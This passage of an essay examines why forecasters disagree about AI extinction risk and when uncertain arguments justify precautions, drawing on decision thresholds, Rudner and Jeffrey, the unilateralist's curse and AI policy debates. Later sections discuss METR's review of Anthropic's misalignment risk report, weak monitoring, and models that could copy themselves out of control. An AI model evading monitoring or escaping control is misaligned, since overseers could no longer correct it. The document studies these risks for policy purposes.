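Karger and colleagues thought the lack of persuasion among participants would be puzzling if they were Bayesians weighing subtle clues, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. People can do this more freely about the distant future, because nobody will soon show that they are wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues reported that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

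Both findings fit the bias explanation, but they have other explanations too. According to the usual argument for AI risk, disaster comes only once AI is much more capable than people, so an unbiased person who accepted the argument would also make extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. People who mostly talk to others with the same concerns will naturally overestimate how common those concerns are. Sceptics can also be biased, because evidence that everyone may die is very unpleasant. Aumann reported a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information for that reason.

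Large disagreements do not require large biases. The odds for a probability of 20% are about 208 times the odds for 0.12%. If one person's prior odds are six times another's, and that person also gives six times as much weight to each of two independent arguments, their final odds differ by a factor of 216. Each of those differences could come from honest judgement or from bias, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much bias there is.

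Other evidence, such as a predictable pattern of revisions, would show more. Aaronson notes that an ideal reasoner always expects their future estimate to equal, on average, their present one. If superforecasters raised their AI forecasts year after year, so that outsiders could predict the next rise, this would suggest they were holding too firmly to their earlier views. One or two rises would not be enough, because surprising events should change everyone's forecasts.

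Experimenters can also vary the format in which people give probabilities, which should not affect their estimates. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, because experts had mostly thought about the topics before and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Randomly assigning half of each group to each format would show how much of their disagreement depends on the format.

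A third approach is to see whether people apply the same standards to evidence on both sides. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Each group thought the study that supported its own view was better conducted. This doesn't prove bias, because a surprising result is some reason to suspect a flaw in the method. A better test would ask sceptical and concerned participants to judge the method of an AI experiment before and after learning its result. If they found serious flaws only after seeing that the result contradicted their view, and did so as often in experiments that independent reviewers had found sound as in the rest, bias would be the more likely explanation.

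## When a suggestive argument is enough to act on

A heuristic argument can be too weak to convince people of its conclusion and still strong enough to change what they should do. Somebody who thinks rain is unlikely may take an umbrella anyway, because carrying it is a small nuisance and getting soaked would ruin the day. For the same reason, people who disagree about how probable a danger is can still agree on what to do about it.

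### The threshold for a precaution

Suppose that a precaution costs C, and that it would avert a loss L if a certain danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss of pL, while someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

If C is 5 and L is 100, measured in the same units, the threshold is 5%. At a 10% probability of danger, doing nothing carries an expected loss of 10, which is more than the 5 the precaution requires, so a person should take the precaution even though they think it 90% likely that there is no danger. At a 2% probability, the expected loss is only 2, so the precaution isn't worth taking.

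This assumes the precaution always works. If it prevents the loss only half the time, its expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles to 10%. Any new dangers it creates count toward C.

An argument changes a person's decision only if it moves their probability across the threshold for acting. Suppose the threshold for taking a precaution is 5% and the argument has a likelihood ratio of 3. A person who starts at 3% moves to about 8.5% and should now take the precaution. A person who starts at 0.5% moves to about 1.5% and should not, while one who starts at 20% should have taken it already. The argument matters only to people who start between about 1.7% and 5%.

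The threshold also shows when a disagreement about risk matters. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. If L is 100, the sceptic should pay up to 0.12 to remove the risk and the concerned participant up to 20. Both should accept a precaution that costs 0.1 and refuse one that costs 30. They need to settle their disagreement only for precautions that cost between 0.12 and 20, such as one that costs 5.

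### Waiting for better information

The simple rule assumes that people decide once and never revisit the decision. Often they can wait, or take a precaution for a while and then drop it. Suppose the precaution costs 1 a year for five years. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the loss of 100 is certain to come within those five years and has a 20% chance of coming in the first. A study will show at the end of the first year whether the danger is real.

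| Plan | Expected cost if p is 10% | Expected cost if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 10 | 3 |
| Take it for all five years | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the study, then take it only if the danger is real | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Take it for one year, then continue only if the danger is real | 1.4 | 1.1 |

At 10%, the best plan is to start at once and stop if the study finds no danger. At 3%, waiting for the study is better than starting at once, and much better than dismissing the danger for good. If the loss could not happen in the first year, waiting would also be best at 10%, with an average cost of only 0.4.

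These results depend on being able to change course. If nobody could lift the precaution once it was in place, the last plan would not be available. If the loss is irreversible, as extinction would be, nobody can correct the mistake of having waited too long. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action cannot be undone and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. This favours delaying an irreversible step, such as releasing a dangerous system that anyone can copy. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if people die of a disease that the system would have helped to cure.

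Waiting is also pointless if the information never comes. The participants in the 2023 study expected that answering even their best questions would do little to settle their disagreement. Anyone who proposes waiting for evidence about AI should therefore say what evidence they mean and why it is likely to come in time to avoid the danger.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on how much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot just report what is true and leave others to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he said, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch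 of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Even statistical testing involves this risk. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A tester who wanted 99.9% confidence could claim only that the rate was below about 1 in 430. Both figures are mathematically correct, but mathematics doesn't determine which one a tester should use for a pacemaker. Rudner quoted a statement in a textbook of his day that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

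His main critic was Richard Jeffrey. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956), he accepted that a decision to act depends on how bad an error would be, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. If tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, the same probability might be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child. A scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

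Rudner had foreseen this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% accepts the hypothesis that it is 98%, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear what a scientist does when writing down a number. Jeffrey also conceded that his view assumes a satisfactory theory of probability, and that it hardly resembles actual science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

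Jeffrey's division of labour seems right wherever people can supply a trustworthy probability. They roughly can for the last batch of vaccine, but not for the risk from AGI. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these scientists have to communicate their results in a particular form, and that for practical reasons they cannot do so without making value judgements. For example, an adviser who must call a risk "low", "moderate" or "high" has to decide where "low" ends, and a reader who sees only the word cannot undo that decision.

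### Trying and stopping

At the end of his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that in a modern democratic society "a rough intuition is often enough to initiate a project", even a large one, but that getting somebody else's work banned takes either an ironclad logical argument or a lot of hysteria. He thought he could therefore attract enough helpers to build OpenCog on the basis of his intuitions, but that the institute's intuitions about danger would not be enough to halt it. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser had not said he wanted a halt.

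Goertzel was describing how society works, but the same asymmetry is often defensible as a norm. When a project fails, the people who chose to join it usually bear most of the loss. If they put in 1 and have a 5% chance of getting back 100, they should try it, even though it will probably fail. A ban, by contrast, restricts people who disagree with it and prevents everyone from learning whether the idea would have worked.

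Where failure would hurt people outside the company, governments often require the company to show that its product is safe, rather than requiring others to show that it is dangerous. No company may sell a new medicine or start up a nuclear reactor on a rough intuition that it is safe. The United States began to require evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction can't wait for a comparable disaster before acting, which is one reason they rely on arguments.

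Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, identified a further problem with letting everyone act on their own judgement. Suppose several groups could each start a project that would affect everybody, and the project is in fact harmful. If each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

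1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty groups it is 88%. The risk is this high even though no group is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them. If the ten groups decided by majority vote, they would approve the harmful project only about once in 6,800 cases.

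One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Goertzel's asymmetry does badly by this test if the project is to switch on a system that could escape control, because when any group may act on a rough intuition, the most optimistic group makes the decision. The asymmetry does much better for the early work on OpenCog, since a program that controls a virtual dog harms nobody if its designers are wrong. But the same group, with the same optimism, may carry the project from that early work to a system that could escape control. Even if progress were as gradual as Goertzel expected, somebody would still have to be willing and able to stop the project.

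The 65% figure assumes that the groups err independently. If all ten relied on the same argument, they would all be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote would not help. Real AI developers hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so the true figure for ten of them probably lies between 10% and 65%.

The same formula is a reason not to give everybody the power to stop a project. If any one of ten regulators could veto a beneficial system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they would block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as a possible example. The curse is therefore an argument against letting the person with the most extreme judgement decide, whether that person wants to go ahead or to stop.

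They suggest several remedies. People can share their information, or defer to a law or a vote while still disagreeing privately. Someone who can do neither should consider what it would mean if no one else were willing to act, and require a stronger case before going ahead. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the project looks at all beneficial. If four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if it looks beneficial by at least one standard deviation of their usual error. A vote limited to those able to carry out the project, such as a vote among AGI companies, would leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea.

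Critics of the unilateralist's curse point to the good that lone dissenters have done. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed doing so. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse partly offset that hostility. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* sides with the critics and notes that people mention the curse especially when they want to keep someone else from acting. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not apply to every group of agents, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That is true of the agents in the model, but much more doubtful for people who have spent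 years and a great deal of money on a project.

People have also stopped research without a conclusive argument. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They held a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing. Suggestive arguments were enough because the researchers chose the halt themselves and expected it to end, so they gave up little. The halt resembles the last plan in the table above.

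### Small probabilities and enormous losses

The threshold C/L is awkward because it falls towards zero as L grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify almost any precaution. Jeffrey noticed this pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though knowledge may be unobtainable. Jeffrey gave playful values to knowledge and wasted effort, and calculated that inquiry is rational even if the chance of success is one in a thousand. Pascal's wager, that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, works the same way.

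In 2007 Yudkowsky turned the pattern into a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number so large that, multiplied by your tiny probability, it outweighs five dollars. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep the money, but they disagree about why. One answer is that the probability should shrink at least as fast as the threatened number grows, because anybody can add zeros to a threat. Another is that there should be a limit to how bad we count any outcome as being. A third is that paying might be just as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. Ord and colleagues made the same point about dropping a pencil.

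Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust anyone who argues for drastic measures from a one in a trillion chance of doom, but it doesn't justify ignoring a 5% chance, or even the sceptics' 0.12%. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to precaution on different grounds in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If a government must avoid everything that might cause serious harm, it has no acceptable options, because every option carries risks. Giving up nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal. Precaution seems to offer guidance only when people notice one set of risks and overlook the others.

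This objection doesn't affect the rule p > C/L if C includes the harm that the precaution does. Sunstein also made an exception for catastrophes. If people cannot assign probabilities, and the precaution is not itself ruinous, it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey had considered this rule, called minimax, and thought it absurdly pessimistic as a general policy, since it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen. But he allowed that maximum caution might sometimes be wise and regretted that nobody had worked out when. Sunstein's conditions are one attempt to do so, but they do not settle the matter for AI, because people who expect great benefits from AI, or fear that a halt would leave it to a hostile government, deny that the precaution would do little harm.

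### Unreliable estimates and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) criticise estimates of p, the probability in the formula. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, but human extinction by AI has none. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, but estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by orders of magnitude.

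A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't fully help either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from a standard score that the first was better. This point is strong for estimates of 1% or less but weaker for an estimate of 20%, because someone who often gave 20% to things that hardly ever happen would soon have a bad record. Against such estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other point, that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

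They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. They therefore set aside the ways forecasters might have underestimated the risk. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

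One reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can claim, as they do, that restrictions are likely to increase it. The reader also asked why policies should not have to be helpful if the risk is high. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to choose. If it declines a fully effective precaution that costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100, it acts as if the probability of that loss were below 5%.

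Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification holds despite these objections, but how much justification is needed depends on what the government wants to do. An official owes an industry a much better explanation for closing it down than for asking it to fill in a form.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, base their reply on this difference. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering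 powerful models, letting outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

The earlier table shows how valuable such evidence can be. At a 10% risk, the best plan has an expected loss of 5 without the study and 1.4 with it. The study is therefore worth up to 3.6, even though it prevents nothing itself. This holds only if the rules produce evidence about the danger in question. Officials can learn from a register of large models who is building them, but not whether the models would seize power.

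Casper and colleagues also warn that the existing evidence is a biased sample, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. An unprecedented failure leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine such flights rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

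Their historical argument is less convincing. They compare recent calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's in the 1960s, and show that the wording is hard to tell apart. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But the tobacco companies were wrong because good evidence already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The history shows that companies can call for more evidence to cause delay, so we should ask who is making the call. But a company that would benefit from delay can still be right that the evidence is thin.

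The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance so quickly that they are unprepared. The report noted two partial solutions. Developers and governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when certain warning signs appear, or they can require evidence of safety before a release, but in both cases someone must decide how much evidence is enough.

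### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's safety policy includes such a warning sign, a threshold concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In an earlier version of its share prospectus, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November 2026 it stated that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because Mythos 5.2 can fall short of the threshold even if the company expects its research to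 reach that pace.

It makes sense to raise an alarm based on an expectation. If the company waited until it had observed the doubling, it would start preparing when it already had half as much time for each further advance. A false alarm would create some unnecessary work. The expectation also had some support. On 5 November, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other readers have to take much of this on trust.

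The same kind of evidence is less satisfactory when a company uses it to conclude there is no danger. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. By then, models did so well on most of the relevant tests that the results were no longer informative. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

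If a 5% probability of danger is enough to justify a precaution, a person must be more than 95% sure of safety to justify going without it. The opinions of 16 colleagues could easily be enough to justify taking the precaution but not enough to justify skipping it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its review of 20 October 2026, METR assessed a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

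These judgements are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is as low as a company says. The reviewer's best guess is then that the company is right, but if the other 20% includes catastrophe, 80% confidence is far too low to rule it out. This fits Rudner's argument, since the reviewer holds the same evidence to two standards depending on how serious each mistake would be. METR published its best guess separately from its opinion of the evidence, which is closer to what Jeffrey wanted than a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

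METR's doubt about the methods limits how reassuring Anthropic's findings can be. Suppose the company had a 95% chance of finding nothing alarming if the risk was low, and a 70% chance if it was high. Finding nothing alarming would then favour low risk by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.4. METR agreed with the company mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. That is a reasonable heuristic argument, but it weakens as models become more capable. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too confident. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of selective disclosure.

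### Anthropic's draft bill

The strictest of the three standards is in a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

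This is close to Goertzel's 2012 statement that stopping somebody else's work takes an ironclad argument. There are good reasons to make it hard to stop someone's work. Officials can be wrong or politically motivated, and a court makes them state their case and lets the developer answer. Such a requirement also protects useful models from people who want to obstruct them.

The threshold would depend on how judges read the words. If they required a catastrophe to be more likely than not, it would be 50%, which is right only if blocking the model would do half as much harm as the catastrophe. If they accepted that a 5% chance of catastrophe is a catastrophic risk, the threshold would be far lower.

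The word "imminent" is harder to defend, because it suits dangers that people can see coming and still stop at the last moment. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that has been stolen or has copied itself elsewhere. If a model could spread this way, the best time to act may be well before the harm is imminent, when the government has only heuristic arguments and a few experiments to show a judge.

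A law could instead require less evidence for a short block than for a long one. A court might suspend a release for 60 days on a credible argument that the model could do irreversible harm, give independent evaluators access to the model during that time, and extend the block only if the evaluators found evidence of that risk. American courts already do something similar with preliminary injunctions, which they can grant before a full trial to prevent harm that no later judgment could repair. If the argument was wrong, the developer would lose two months. How much that matters depends on how often officials request such blocks and how far a competitor could get in the meantime.
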